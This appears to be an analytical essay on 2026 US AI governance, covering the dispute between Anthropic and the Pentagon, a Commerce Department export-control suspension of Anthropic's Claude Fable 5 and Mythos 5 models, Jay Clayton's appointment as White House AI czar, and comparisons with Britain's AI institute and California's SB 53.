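Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security had already told agencies to buy from several companies. Kratsios said it "ensures no entity can disable AI systems", according to The News International's *US plans to accelerate development and use of AI for national security* (2026). The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, which is less than Anthropic wanted, since the company's own ban applied to mass surveillance that might be legal. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. The immediate effect of Anthropic's stand was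 therefore to make officials less dependent on any company that might take a similar position.

Anthropic's veterans did not prevent the designation, and the company's only successes so far have come from its lawyers. Party loyalty does not fully explain the failure, because the council included people who had served Trump. What its members did in private is unknown. They may have urged the company to compromise, lobbied old colleagues without success, or not been involved. The company kept its two limits despite considerable harm to itself, which counts against critics who expect security hires to turn AI companies into obliging contractors.

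### Nineteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for all customers the same day, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Online services seldom know their users' citizenship, so Anthropic probably had little choice. The law firm thought other AI developers should now consider whether they needed a way to check it.

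*Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reported that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. The AI risk field had imagined a very different process, in which a testing institute finds a danger and officials act on the result.

Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a release. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government instead used export controls, which are designed to keep goods from foreigners. As a result, the directive treated foreigners as the danger and did not itself bar Americans from using the model, even though a model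 that can break into computer systems is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one.

Anthropic and the department spent the next two weeks negotiating. Commerce dropped the license requirement on 30 June after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, and customers began regaining access on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, though AI safety researchers use the word in a quite different sense.

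Anthropic's policy staff were unusually well prepared for this dispute. Tarun Chhabra had led export control policy in Biden's White House, and the department he used to coordinate was now applying its powers to his employer. His experience did not stop the directive, though it may have shortened it. No public account describes who negotiated or what persuaded Lutnick, and the government's interest in having a leading American model on sale could explain the quick settlement just as well.

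Anthropic agreed to what Commerce wanted and settled with the department in 19 days. It refused what Hegseth wanted, and its fight with the Pentagon was still in court after nine months. This suggests that former officials are more useful for negotiating how a company complies than for protecting it when it refuses, though two cases are too few to be sure.

### An intelligence chief takes over

In early October Trump gave the White House AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, reported that Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the first to hold the role in Trump's second term. Clayton's job extends well beyond espionage, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White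 House AI czar*, describes him as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

On paper, this looks like the outcome that critics of securitization feared. Clayton's office oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so one official now coordinates both the rules for AI companies and the agencies that want to use those companies' models for spying.

Clayton came from outside the security world. He had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). He had been intelligence director for two months. When Trump nominated him in June, an official told Axios that the president wanted to wind down much of the intelligence director's office and leave Clayton a smaller one (Axios' *Trump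 picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* (2026)). Trump probably chose Clayton as a manager he trusted, rather than to put intelligence agencies in charge of AI.

The early measures also look fairly ordinary. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton's task force is trying to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, and that he has had mostly good reviews in Washington. An office devoted to secrets is an odd place to run public policy from, and a later director with a security background might use it differently. After two months, it is too early to say more.

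The people the AI risk field hired did not bring any of this about. Most of the recruits who reached the White House left in January 2025, and several now work for companies that must ask Clayton's task force for a hearing.

### Without the recruits

Britain, the obvious comparison, set up its institute in the same month as the US. Its first leader, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor, and its early researchers came mostly from AI companies and universities. The British government gave the taskforce that became the institute £100 million, many times the American office's first budget. The institute kept its testing work through a change of governing party in 2024 and its own renaming in 2025, and the prime minister was still quoting its warnings in November 2026.

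Britain created its institute without someone like Matheny, although security officials were involved, and the head of GCHQ sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Britain also differs from the US in ways unrelated to hiring, since its ministers face fewer companies with the power to resist them. Even with these differences, the comparison makes it likely that the US would have created a similar institute anyway. Commerce announced the American institute during the British government's AI summit, when most rich countries were worried about ChatGPT's successors.

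American groups without security credentials offer a second comparison. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after state officials of both parties, child safety groups and musicians campaigned against the ban. That September California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Its sponsors included Encode, a student-founded advocacy group. The law restored much of what Biden's executive order had required, in the state where most of the companies are based.

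The comparison makes the outsiders look somewhat more successful than they were. A year earlier, many of the same groups had backed SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, and the Trump administration has since tried to override state AI laws. SB 53 outlasted Biden's reporting duty mainly because it is a statute, which RAND could not have given the president. Still, the record suggests that advocates of a safety rule who have to choose where to focus would do better with legislatures than with the executive branch, where security credentials matter most.

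Outsiders have had access too. Daniel Kokotajlo has never held a security post, but Vice President Vance told an interviewer in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote. There is no sign that it changed Vance's policy at the time, which is a reason not to equate access with influence for either recruits or outsiders.

The administration's return to testing in 2026 is the development hardest to credit to advocacy. Officials who had dismissed AI safety for a year changed course within weeks of seeing what Anthropic's Mythos could do to computer systems. They would probably have done so even if no former CSET employees had worked in Washington. The recruits may have helped them react faster, because the testing office, its agreements with companies and the NSA's role in classified tests all dated from the Biden years. Nobody knows how long officials would have taken to set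 these up from scratch.

Of the policies that lasted, chip controls are the most likely to have looked different without the recruits, at least in timing and reach. They also have the most support from China hawks in both parties. Where the AI risk field wanted something that officials already had reason to want, its recruits got it early and much of it lasted. They had less success with the reporting duty and tests for autonomy, which depended on officials sharing the field's particular worry.

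That pattern could mean that the recruits gave up the field's aims for the government's, or only that some requests are easier to grant. Telling which would require comparing drafts of Biden's order and memorandum from before and after RAND and the former CSET staff worked on them, to see which of the staff's requests were not met, but those drafts are not public.
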